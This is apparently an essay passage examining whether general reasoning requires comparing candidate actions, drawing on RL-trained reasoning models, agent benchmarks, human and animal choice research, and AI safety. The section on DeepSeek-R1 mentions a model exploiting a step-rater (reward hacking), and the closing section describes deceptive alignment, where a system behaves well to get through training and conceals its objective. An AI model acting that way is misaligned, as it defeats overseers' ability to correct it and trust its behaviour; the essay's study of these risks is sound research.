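A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of the 16 sampled answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore scores candidate answers, but the finished model may or may not have an internal criterion of its own.

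The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In the paper's best-known example, the model tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice to get a fourth-degree equation, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment" and starts again.

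The example shows little more than the model abandoning a line of work. In the paper's abridged trace, the second attempt starts by squaring both sides, as the first did, and the text contains no reason for preferring either attempt. The word counts are also hard to interpret. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, which caused a jump in both length and accuracy. Some of the increase in "wait" could reflect longer answers.

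Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced where the word "wait" comes from. They examined 18 models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning, all built on base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still almost never used the word. One of these models went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" 4 times in 2.4 million tokens, although its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. Other phrases for reconsidering, such as "hold on" and "let me check", didn't take its place.

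Models mostly pick up the word from training data. Of 14 models fine-tuned on written reasoning from base models that didn't use the word, 13 began using it. In the OLMo-3 family, whose developers published every training stage, the word appeared when they added reasoning traces to the training text, and later reinforcement learning more than doubled its frequency. So reinforcement learning can make a model announce doubts more often, but it rarely creates the habit, and accuracy can rise a great deal without the habit.

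These models may still have been checking their work, since a model can check a sum without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues also tested whether models use such words in response to mistakes. They gave models the beginning of a correct solution, and a copy with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether such a word followed within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of these words distinguished the two cases better, but the words also appeared more readily in general. This is reasonable evidence that some internal process reacts to errors. The word would then signal that a step had gone wrong, which is less than a rating that ranks several options.

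### Why DeepSeek gave up on explicit search

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports two failed attempts to build the scoring in. One used a process reward model, a second network that rates each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. The model in training also learned to exploit the rater's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

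The other attempt copied AlphaZero. The researchers had the model divide its answers into parts, searched over the parts guided by a value network, and trained both the model and the network on what the search found. This works in chess because a position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 27,000 ways to play the next three. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^15 ways to write the next three, so the researchers limited how far the search could expand each part, which sometimes left it stuck on mediocre solutions. They also couldn't train a value network accurate enough to keep improving the model.

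This evidence concerns what training tends to produce, and it favours the opponents of explicit scoring. A single reward at the end taught reasoning better than step-by-step ratings, which were the more obvious method. But DeepSeek's researchers say their failed attempts don't show that the scoring methods can't work, and they report that both kinds of scoring can still help a finished model choose among answers. The success of the single reward also doesn't show what the model does inside its chain of thought, and the researchers describe their approach as encouraging search within the text.

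### Suppressing the second thoughts

If checking and backtracking produce a model's accuracy, preventing them should lower it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) tests this by stopping models from writing the 15 words that most often introduced a reflection in 32 runs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on competition problems. The paper reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance.

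*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a gentler version, which targets reflections that only confirm a step that was already correct. The model tends to give the first word of these reflections a low probability. Blocking "wait" only when its probability was at most about 0.3 shortened the answers without reducing performance. The model could still start a necessary reflection with another word.

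That last detail limits what either experiment can show. Banning "wait" stops a model from writing the word, but the model can still check its work and change course. To test whether evaluation matters, an experiment would have to disable the checking itself or falsify its results, as in the edited trace above.

Still, the experiments suggest that much of the visible reconsidering is unnecessary, and *Oops, Wait* (2026) offers an explanation. It tracks the probability of the answer through a trace and finds that it often jumps at a particular point. Before the jump, "wait" usually reopens the problem or explores an alternative, while after it the word usually introduces a second look at something the model has already settled. Counting the word combines these two uses, even though removing the later one should do little harm and removing the earlier one could do a lot.

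### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

The reasoning a model writes down could differ from how it reached its answer. This would undermine any conclusion drawn from reading traces, including that the model scored its candidates in the trace about 24.

There are good reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work which found that many reasoning steps contribute little to the answer and that reflections after an answer mostly confirm it. The style of the text also depends partly on what developers want to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding thinking and later rewarded the model for keeping to one language. Those examples are part of the reason DeepSeek-R1's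 reasoning can sound like a person weighing things up. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly lowered performance.

Models can also change their answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason through repeated internal steps and produce no text in between. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, one of these models favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently to another. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option worded most like the question, so the model often seems to move from a superficial match to a better answer.

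The paper calls this directed error correction and reports that accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked. But only 52% of the reversals ended at the correct answer, and the higher accuracy is a correlation. The model may reverse itself more often on questions it can eventually solve. The question also listed the four options, so the model didn't have to generate candidates.

However, the text is connected to what happens inside the network. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in a model's activations that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Intervening on these features also changed the model's subsequent reasoning. Depending on the feature, the model restarted from the beginning, recalled a fact, expressed uncertainty or double-checked. The word therefore reflects an earlier internal state that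 affects the reasoning, but a reader of the text sees only the word.

A chain of thought is probably better evidence of how a model reasons on hard problems, where the dispute about scoring matters most, than on easy ones. If a single pass is enough to find the answer, the text can contain almost anything without affecting it. If the problem needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, the model has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the text is an obvious place. An error in the text should then lead to a wrong answer.

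### Many answers and a selector

The simplest way to add selection from outside the model is majority voting, in which software samples many answers from the model and returns the most common one. *DeepSeek-R1* compares how voting affects different models' performance on AIME 2024.

| Model | One answer | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long chains of thought, barely benefits. DeepSeek's researchers argue this is because its samples are independent, while a chain of thought can build on earlier failed attempts. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their training, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from backtracking.

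Voting estimates which answer the model is most likely to give, which isn't necessarily a good answer. It resembles scoring in that it rates several candidates, but it rates them only by their number of votes. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its mistakes are widely scattered, voting over many samples will nearly always find the right answer. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, voting will almost always pick the wrong one.

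DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one correct answer in 64 attempts on 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (90.0%). Voting solved 26 of them, and a perfect selector would have solved all 27. No method of selection could have solved the other three, because the model never answered them correctly.

A verifier, which is a program or second model that judges each answer, is a better candidate for an internal criterion, at least if we count it as part of the system. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, and a perfect verifier would find it. But verifiers make mistakes. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right 69% of the time when the model's success rate is 10%, but only 17% of the time when it is 1%, because far fewer of the answers being checked are right. Selecting answers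 with a verifier is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, unless the verifier makes no mistakes.

Checking can be exact in mathematics and programming. In formal proof search, the model proposes steps and a proof checker accepts or rejects each one by fixed rules. In evolutionary search, software keeps a collection of programs, has the model modify the better ones, runs the new versions and keeps those that score highest. Both systems pass the three-part test easily, and someone could replace the scoring rule without changing the model. They are evidence that scoring is useful, but they don't show that the model scores anything when it proposes a step. They also need a criterion that a program can apply, and a medical study or a seating plan may not have one.

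### The plans agents declare and the plans they follow

Software agents built on language models often write a plan before they act. If the plan guided their actions, it would be an easy place to look for candidate actions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow their plans, using three models on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench).

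In one condition, the model wrote a plan and then chose actions one at a time in an ordinary loop, with the plan in view. The researchers counted a plan as preserved if its steps occurred in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. By their summary, agents preserved their plans in 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, though one model did so in only 12% of software repairs. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, agents preserved their plans in 42–68% of runs. They preserved longer plans less often. On the household tasks, one model preserved 37% of plans with four or five steps, 21% of those with six or seven, and none of the few with eight to ten.

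These figures are approximate. The researchers had two people judge 100 of the household runs, and the two agreed on only 71%. Agreement between the automatic check and either person was about as weak. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. In one run, the model declared two possible paths, one for a tomato in the fridge and one for a tomato on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato there. It seems to have ruled out one path because of what it found in the kitchen, without comparing the two in advance.

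Another condition, called Search, required the comparison. The model wrote up to four candidate plans (3.35 on average), software carried out each one from a fresh start, and a judging model used a written rubric to pick the best run. The judge couldn't see whether a run had succeeded. These are the success rates on the household tasks.

| Model | No plan | Plan in view | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
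| DeepSeek-V4 | 44% | 48% | 92% |
| Qwen3.6 | 54% | 54% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 | 11% | 15% | 50% |

Search makes several attempts at each task, so Oota and colleagues ran a control in which the agent without a plan made three independent attempts and the same judge chose among them. Search still did better by 12 to 38 percentage points on the household tasks and by 15 to 23 on WebArena. On Mind2Web the differences were smaller and varied between models. So extra attempts and a judge don't explain all of search's advantage. Perhaps writing different plans in advance makes the attempts less likely to repeat the same mistake.

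Search wasn't always the best method, however. On software repairs, all three models did best when they split the task into sub-goals and gave these to separate workers. Search also relies on resetting the world after each attempt, as if Ann drove all five routes, returning to the junction after each, before making the delivery. In Demski's terms, the reset turns a control problem into a selection problem, but most real tasks can't be reset.

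Rating plans before acting worked much less well. A judging model scored each plan's quality without seeing the outcome, and the scores hardly correlated with success (0.18 at most). Among DeepSeek-V4's plans, the Search plans scored lowest but had the highest success rate. The models were also poor at choosing how to plan. When they could pick among four planning methods for each task, their choices did no better than assigning the methods in the same proportions without regard to the task.

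These agents solved many tasks without showing any sign of matching the method to the task. This matters for the argument from novelty, because its defenders can say that a general reasoner must at least compare methods. The models may still have compared particular actions in their private reasoning, which the study wasn't designed to detect.

### Capable without optimising?

In 2019 many people in AI safety expected systems as capable as today's to pursue goals relentlessly. A post from March 2026 observes that language models mostly don't, and attributes this to their structure. It describes a language model as a huge collection of shallow circuits, each of which computes something useful in a few steps. A network can hold far more circuits than it has neurons because the circuits overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The circuits can also work in sequence because they take one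 another's outputs as inputs and correct small errors.

On this account, the model doesn't weigh its options. An equally shallow process has to select which circuits respond to a given text, using features that a few parallel steps can detect. The author finds this consistent with how models behave when stuck. They try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failed attempt to construct a better one. If the account is right, most of the optimisation happened in training.

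Chain of thought is the account's weak point, as its author admits. The author thinks it is too narrow a channel for serious search because each token carries only about ten bits. Commenters replied that attention also lets later forward passes read the internal states of earlier ones, which carry far more information, though a state can only influence layers above the one that produced it. Others pointed out that people can deliberate even though they also have small short-term memories and mostly rely on shallow habits.

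The most damaging comment was that circuits which combine freely can compute almost anything. Computers, for example, are built from logic gates, each about as shallow as a circuit can be. In the trace about 24, one circuit could propose an expression, another could add it up, and a third could compare the total with 24. Each would be little more than a lookup, but together they would generate candidates, rate them and choose. So the account could be right about each circuit without settling whether the circuits together score options.

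Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (April 2026) makes a claim about performance rather than mechanism. It holds that a language model can do a task if and only if it has trained on "sufficiently similar" ones. A task's rarity should therefore predict a model's failures better than a person's. For example, a good human chess player can cope with slightly altered rules, while a language model should get much worse.

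The theory allows for models solving rare tasks that break down into common ones. Hardly anyone has ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is routine. The theory also explains why models fail at long tasks, which have more parts that could be rare. If each part has a 2% chance of being too rare, a task with 10 parts contains such a part 18% of the time, and one with 100 parts does 87% of the time.

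Erich Grunewald's *Against LLM Reductionism* (2023) had already answered an earlier form of this view, that a model is "just" a lookup table, which suggests that it memorises and can't generalise. Grunewald cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. Cunningham's version is harder to refute because it doesn't define "sufficiently similar". If a model solves a strange problem, one can always say that the problem broke down into familiar parts. Most of the difficulty is then in finding the right parts, and the theory doesn't explain how a model does that. The model might recognise a pattern, or it might try several breakdowns and reject the bad ones.

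### A test with unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like environments designed to be unfamiliar. There are no instructions, so the player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, in the revision of April 2026). Both accounts could easily explain that result.

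The scores then rose quickly. The foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). This rules out the simple version of the lookup view, in which language models can never do unfamiliar tasks. It is also hard to reconcile with the shallow-circuits post's suggestion that progress will level off. However, the post also allows that models may keep improving on what is easy to measure, which includes performance on a public benchmark.

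The lookup theory could still explain the scores if developers trained the newer models on many similar games, since the tasks would then be "sufficiently similar." The scores can't rule this out. They also don't show whether GPT-6 Astra compares possible moves. A model could learn a new game by rating several plans before each move, but it could also do so by testing hypotheses one at a time or correcting its errors as it goes.

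The foundation's figure of 62.7% comes from its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation uses the same harness for every developer. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text it can read back as it plays. The difference of 37 percentage points depended on software around the model, and the feature that the foundation singles out manages memory rather than scoring moves.

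## How people and animals choose

People learn new games, plan weddings and repair machines they have never seen before, so they clearly reason generally. It is much less clear how often they compare candidate actions when they do. Much of the evidence comes from fitting models to people's behavior, because people are unreliable at reporting how they make decisions, even though most would say they compare actions all the time.

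### Experts who see the move

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players of different strengths the same positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. The players considered several moves and imagined the replies, which looks like scoring. The best players chose better moves than strong amateurs did, but they didn't examine many more possibilities or look much further ahead. They differed most clearly in perception. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, a master could put nearly all the pieces back in place, and weaker players couldn't.

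According to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, template theory holds that chess experts remember typical configurations of pieces together with the moves that usually suit them. A familiar configuration therefore brings a good move to mind. The theory explains where a player's candidate moves come from, but the player may still compare them.

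In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about hard decisions at real fires, and found even less comparison of options than in chess. The commanders mostly described acting on the first workable option. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that usually suits it, imagined carrying it out, and gave the order if they foresaw no problem.

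Such a commander scores candidate actions only if he rejects his first idea. Suppose he imagines sending a crew up the stairs, realises that the stairs won't hold, and thinks of a ladder instead. He has rated two plans by the same standard, one after the other, and passes the three-part test. If the stairs look sound, he considers only one plan and fails the first condition. He has an internal criterion in both cases, because he would drop a plan if he predicted a bad enough result. Interviews may undercount comparisons, since people can forget an option they rejected in a second or two.

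### What practice changes

De Groot's result suggests that experts recognise more but don't search more. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that practice also makes people search further. Participants played a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. The game is simple enough to model but has about 10^16 possible positions.

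Researchers built a model of how people play a board game. It quickly estimates the value of each position by counting patterns of pieces. It then extends the most promising line of play, drops poor branches, and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as an inattentive person would. When 40 people played one another, the fitted model predicted 41% of the moves that it hadn't been fitted to. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives and found that they needed the tree search to predict people's choices. In a separate experiment, ten players also tended to look at the squares that the model's search visited (average correlation 0.54).

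Thirty people then played for five sessions. Planning depth, the length of the line of best moves in the fitted model's search, rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and playing strength rose by 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, while slightly worse evaluation of positions lowered it by about 7. Depth also increased over 100 games among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

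These results may be compatible with de Groot's. The better players also reconstructed positions from memory more accurately, particularly the patterns that the model uses for evaluation. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper perception lets experts evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead. De Groot also compared people who had already played chess for years, and planning depth may increase mostly early in learning.

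The depth estimates may be too high. The model puts people's planning depth at four to six moves, more than players report, partly because it often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower estimates but still shows the effect of practice. When the researchers allowed 20 seconds per move instead of 5, people planned more deeply but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more patterns.

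### Games nobody has played before

Practised players can rely on what they have learned, so a first game is a better test of general reasoning. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues invented variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules, such as one where completing a line loses the game. They had 302 people play some of these games for the first time, against other beginners.

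The model that best fitted the players' 9,892 moves looks one step ahead. It rates every legal move by how much the move advances the player's own line and hinders the opponent's, then picks one at random, with higher-rated moves more likely to be chosen. It fitted most individual players better than either random play or a search about five moves deep. On average (geometric mean), it made people's actual moves about 1.7 times as probable as the deep search did, but only about twice as probable as random play did, so it leaves much of what beginners do unexplained.

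Collins and colleagues also asked 238 people to judge, from the rules alone, the likely outcome of each of the 121 games. A model that simulates about six quick games between players who look one step ahead explained 81% of the variation in the average judgements, nearly the maximum possible given the noise in the answers. People therefore seem able to simulate a few rounds of a game they have never played.

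This is some of the best evidence that people score candidate actions on unfamiliar problems, as the argument from novelty predicts. But neither of the rival models chose moves by a direct rule, such as "extend your longest line, unless the other player is about to finish theirs." That rule would produce many of the same moves without rating every square. The games also closely resemble tic-tac-toe, so people may have used habits from it. The one-step model did worse on games where completing a line loses, the games where such habits would mislead.

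### Habits and changed outcomes

Outcome devaluation is a classic psychological test of whether an animal's action depends on the result it expects. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets. The rat can't learn anything new about the lever's rewards before its first press, so if it presses less from the start, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with what the pellets are now worth to it.

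When the outcome of pressing a lever loses value, rats often press less after moderate training but continue as before after a lot of training. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) describes insensitivity to changes in the value of outcomes as a hallmark of habit.

Knowing whether an animal is goal-directed or habitual doesn't tell us whether it compares options. The couriers illustrate this. Suppose the hospital stops accepting parcels.

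| Courier | Scores the roads | Stays put when the hospital closes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, with the map | Yes | Yes |
| Ben, with the card | Yes | No |
| Cora, with the rule | No | No |
| Dan, working backward | No | Yes |

Ben's card still shows 13, 11 and 15, so he takes the middle road to the hospital even though it no longer wants the parcel. Dan starts from the goal, finds that there isn't one, and stays where he is. Devaluation therefore tests whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome, not whether the animal compares actions.

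### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a task for people that separates two ways of learning. A player first picks option A or B. A leads to the left room 70% of the time and to the right room 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. In each room the player makes a second choice, which may win money, and the chances of winning drift slowly.

Model-free and model-based learners respond differently to a win after a rare transition. Suppose a player picks A, lands in the right-hand room by chance, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more inclined to pick A again, because A led to a win. A model-based learner uses the transition probabilities. If she now values the right-hand room at 0.8 and the left at 0.4, A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52 and B is worth 0.68, so she switches to B. People's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns, which many researchers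 took as evidence of two systems in the brain, one for habit and one for planning.

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes both model-based and model-free reinforcement learners as choosing actions with high values. The model-based learner works out those values from predictions, while the usual model-free learner stores them, as Ben does. So this division doesn't separate learners that compare actions from learners that don't, either.

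The title of that paper points to one difficulty in interpreting the results. A player might bundle "A, then the upper button" into a single routine and repeat the whole routine after a win. The first choice would then look model-free, whatever process picked the routine. A player could also produce the model-based pattern, which looks like planning, without estimating what anything is worth, by following the rule "after a win, pick the option that usually leads to that room, and after a loss, pick the other." We can't identify the process behind a pattern of choices in such a small task, which is also why we couldn't tell Ann from a version of Cora with a longer rule.

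### Habits without values

Another weakness of the standard picture is that it treats a habit as a choice between stored values. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) point out that psychologists have traditionally understood habits as actions that a stimulus can trigger directly. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues add that on this older view habits form through repetition, whether or not the action brought a reward.

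A simple version of such a rule strengthens whatever the courier has just done. Suppose each trip by the middle road closes a tenth of the gap between the habit's current strength and its maximum of 1. Ten trips then raise its strength from 0 to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. Unlike policy-gradient learning, this rule doesn't use the journey time.

The two accounts predict different behaviour when, for example, roadworks force a courier to use one of two equally fast roads for a month. An unbiased learner of values should end up indifferent between the roads, while the repetition rule predicts that she will keep using the one she got used to. If habits follow the repetition rule, a good part of daily behaviour involves no scoring. But something else still has to choose the action the first few times, and that may well involve comparing options.

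### Neurons that track what an offer is worth

Neuroscientists can look for ratings more directly. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, both juices can be expressed on a single scale, on which a drop of grape is worth three of apple.

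*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes the groups of neurons that such recordings identified. Some respond to the value of one juice on offer, some to which juice the monkey chooses, and some to the value of the chosen offer. A neuron in the last group would respond the same way to one chosen drop of grape as to three chosen drops of apple. This looks a lot like what the three-part test requires: values for the candidates, a common scale and a resulting choice.

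Other findings fit this account. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reports that neurons in this area respond less to an odour that signals a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. A neuron that encoded only the juice's identity shouldn't respond less. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, the same few regions in people seem to track how much someone values money, tastes, smells and attractive faces.

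### The case against a common scale

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that neuroscientists have assumed, without proving it, that the brain chooses by calculating values. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good, that doesn't depend on what else is on offer. They accept that the brain can calculate such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way.

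Their main objection to the recordings is that attention, arousal, the vigour of a movement and other things also rise and fall with value. Many neurons also respond to an option differently depending on the alternative. In an early study, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Such a response may reflect the outcome of a comparison instead of an input to it. Experiments also typically use only a few options, such as different juices, so a neuron that encodes which juice is offered could seem to follow value by chance.

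Hayden and Niv propose stricter tests, and contrast stored values with direct learning of a policy.

| Experiment | If neurons encode value | If they reflect a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offer two 0.05 ml drinks together | They respond as they would to one 0.10 ml drink | The responses need not match |
| Make an item more popular without changing its worth | The response stays the same | The response may follow the preference |
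| Train an animal on two equally good actions | The two values stay equal | One action may win out entirely |

As far as they knew, nobody had run the first test. The second counts somewhat against the value account, because activity in these areas changes when experimenters shift people's preferences by such methods. But a defender can say that the item has become more valuable to the person, and that claim is hard to disprove because researchers infer value from choice.

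In one experiment, people learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. They then had to choose between the option that had won less often in the first pair and the one that had lost less often in the second. If the first wins a pound a quarter of the time and the second loses a pound a quarter of the time, the first is better. Yet people tended to pick the second, as if they had learned to take that option instead of learning what it was worth. But people would make the same mistake if they stored each option's value relative to the other in its pair, so the result is stronger evidence against scoring on an absolute scale than against scoring in general.

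The same goes for several of Hayden and Niv's other alternatives. Someone looking for a flat may compare the rents first and compare the sizes only if the rents are similar. She never computes an overall worth for any flat, but if the rents differ enough, she rates every flat by a common criterion and takes the cheapest, which passes the three-part test. Refuting a universal currency in the brain would therefore not rule out these kinds of comparison. Only Hayden and Niv's preferred alternative, learning policies directly, involves no comparison.

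### Values for learning and values for acting

In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) proposed policy optimisation as a minimal model of how animals learn from reward. Some later data support their proposal. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a policy-learning model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters. But the mice were learning to collect a reward efficiently after a cue, not to choose between offers.

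Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient methods aren't really value-free, because they need values to learn even though they don't consult them to act. A courier who learned only from the first leg of each trip would come to prefer the south road, which reaches the roundabout in three minutes, and would then take 15 minutes to get to the hospital. She has to learn from the total time, and the total from one trip is a rough estimate of the action's value, which the learner uses once and discards. This doesn't show up in experiments with a single choice and an immediate reward, because reward and value are the same there.

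They also dispute that policy learning is simpler. The basic method has to record a whole trip before it can update anything, while a learner that stores values can update after every step.

Both sides can be right, since a policy like Cora's can depend on values during training but not at the junction. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) report such a division in rats.

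Interventions on the brain haven't settled the matter. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or silencing the area has had conflicting effects. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, argue that it helps compare values. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that animals choose just as well with the medial part inactivated. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals don't need the area for simple choices between options whose values they have experienced directly. Perhaps it matters mainly when an animal must work out a value it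 hasn't experienced, which would explain some of the conflict. Other regions carry similar signals, so an animal that still chooses well without this area may be comparing values elsewhere.

### Know-how that nobody worked out

Another challenge to the importance of comparison is that people may owe most of their competence to culture. Bitter cassava, a root that feeds millions of people, can release cyanide. In parts of the Amazon, people make it safe by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it over several days. The poisoning can be slow, so someone who skipped a step might notice nothing wrong for years. It is hard to see how one person could have worked out the whole procedure by imagining alternatives and rating them. More likely, communities built it up over generations as people copied those who seemed to be doing well.

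On this account, human intelligence consists largely of language, imitation and an enormous stock of inherited solutions. A cook who follows the traditional steps is like Cora, except that other people, mostly from earlier generations, kept the notebook of results. Selection among alternatives took place over many lives, so no individual had to hold the alternatives in mind.

The usual reply is that individuals also invent things no tradition supplied. While repairing a model of a Newcomen steam engine in the 1760s, James Watt realised that it wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder it had just cooled. He thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. He had inherited the engine and a good deal of physics, but he came up with this idea himself, without generations of trial and error.

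Watt's case shows that culture can't be the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence for comparison than people often assume. Watt found a fault and worked out what would remove it, which resembles Dan's method, and we can't tell from the story whether he weighed other remedies first. The beginners in Collins and colleagues' study are better evidence for comparison, though on a much smaller scale, because their games had no tradition behind them.

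### Occasional comparison, in one kind of brain

People probably compare candidate actions only occasionally, and usually briefly. In most familiar situations, they rely on habit, recognition and inherited know-how. When those aren't enough, they seem to rate a few possibilities without looking far ahead, though they look further with practice. They also appear to choose when comparing is worth the effort. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* argues that chess players think longer when further thought is more valuable. None of this shows that comparison is unnecessary, because nobody has found a person who copes with a wide range of new problems without ever comparing actions.

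These studies can't establish what other systems need. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that much of the brain's organisation reflects accidents of evolution, such as limits on energy and how embryos develop, and that nobody knows which features general intelligence requires. A brain might compare options simply because that solution evolved and persisted. Conversely, we can't infer from the habits of an animal that can also plan how well it would manage with habits alone.

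Even for people, the evidence rarely meets the causal condition. Nobody can change a single rating in a person's head the way one could change a number on Ben's card. The nearest equivalent in monkeys, electrical stimulation, affects many neurons at once.

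## What the answer implies for AI safety

Safety researchers want to know what an AI system will do in situations its developers never tested. If general reasoning requires scoring candidate actions, every general system has an internal criterion that guides its choices, and researchers could try to find and check it. Otherwise, some capable systems may have no such criterion, though they could still do harm.

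### A criterion that nobody chose

Hubinger and colleagues split the problem of giving a system the right goal in two. Outer alignment means choosing a training measure that matches what the developers want, and inner alignment means getting a learned optimiser's own criterion to match that measure. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second criterion walks past the door. The reward can't correct this after training, when the agent acts on its own criterion.

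In one proposed worst case, called deceptive alignment, a capable system with the wrong criterion works out that behaving well will get it through training, and behaves well for that reason. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats a misaligned learned optimiser as a separate danger from ordinary failures to generalise, partly because the optimiser may conceal its objective.

Hubinger and colleagues also mention that building capable systems that aren't optimisers would avoid the inner alignment problem altogether. If general reasoning requires search, this won't work for systems that reason generally. But a system can score its options without having a dangerous goal. To compare routes, Ann needs only a standard such as "fewest minutes to the address on this parcel", which someone else supplies and which lasts for one trip. The most worrying scenarios usually involve a goal that persists from one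 task to the next, and comparing options doesn't by itself create such a goal.

A system that scores many candidates is also more likely to come across one that its criterion overrates. Suppose a misprint on Ann's map lists a 20-minute road as taking 2 minutes. If she compares only a few routes, she may never consider that road, but if she compares every route in the city, she will choose it whenever it goes roughly her way. Or suppose that one plan in a thousand gets the top score by mistake. A system that rates 10 plans has about a 1% chance of encountering such a plan. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 plans and almost 100% with 10,000.

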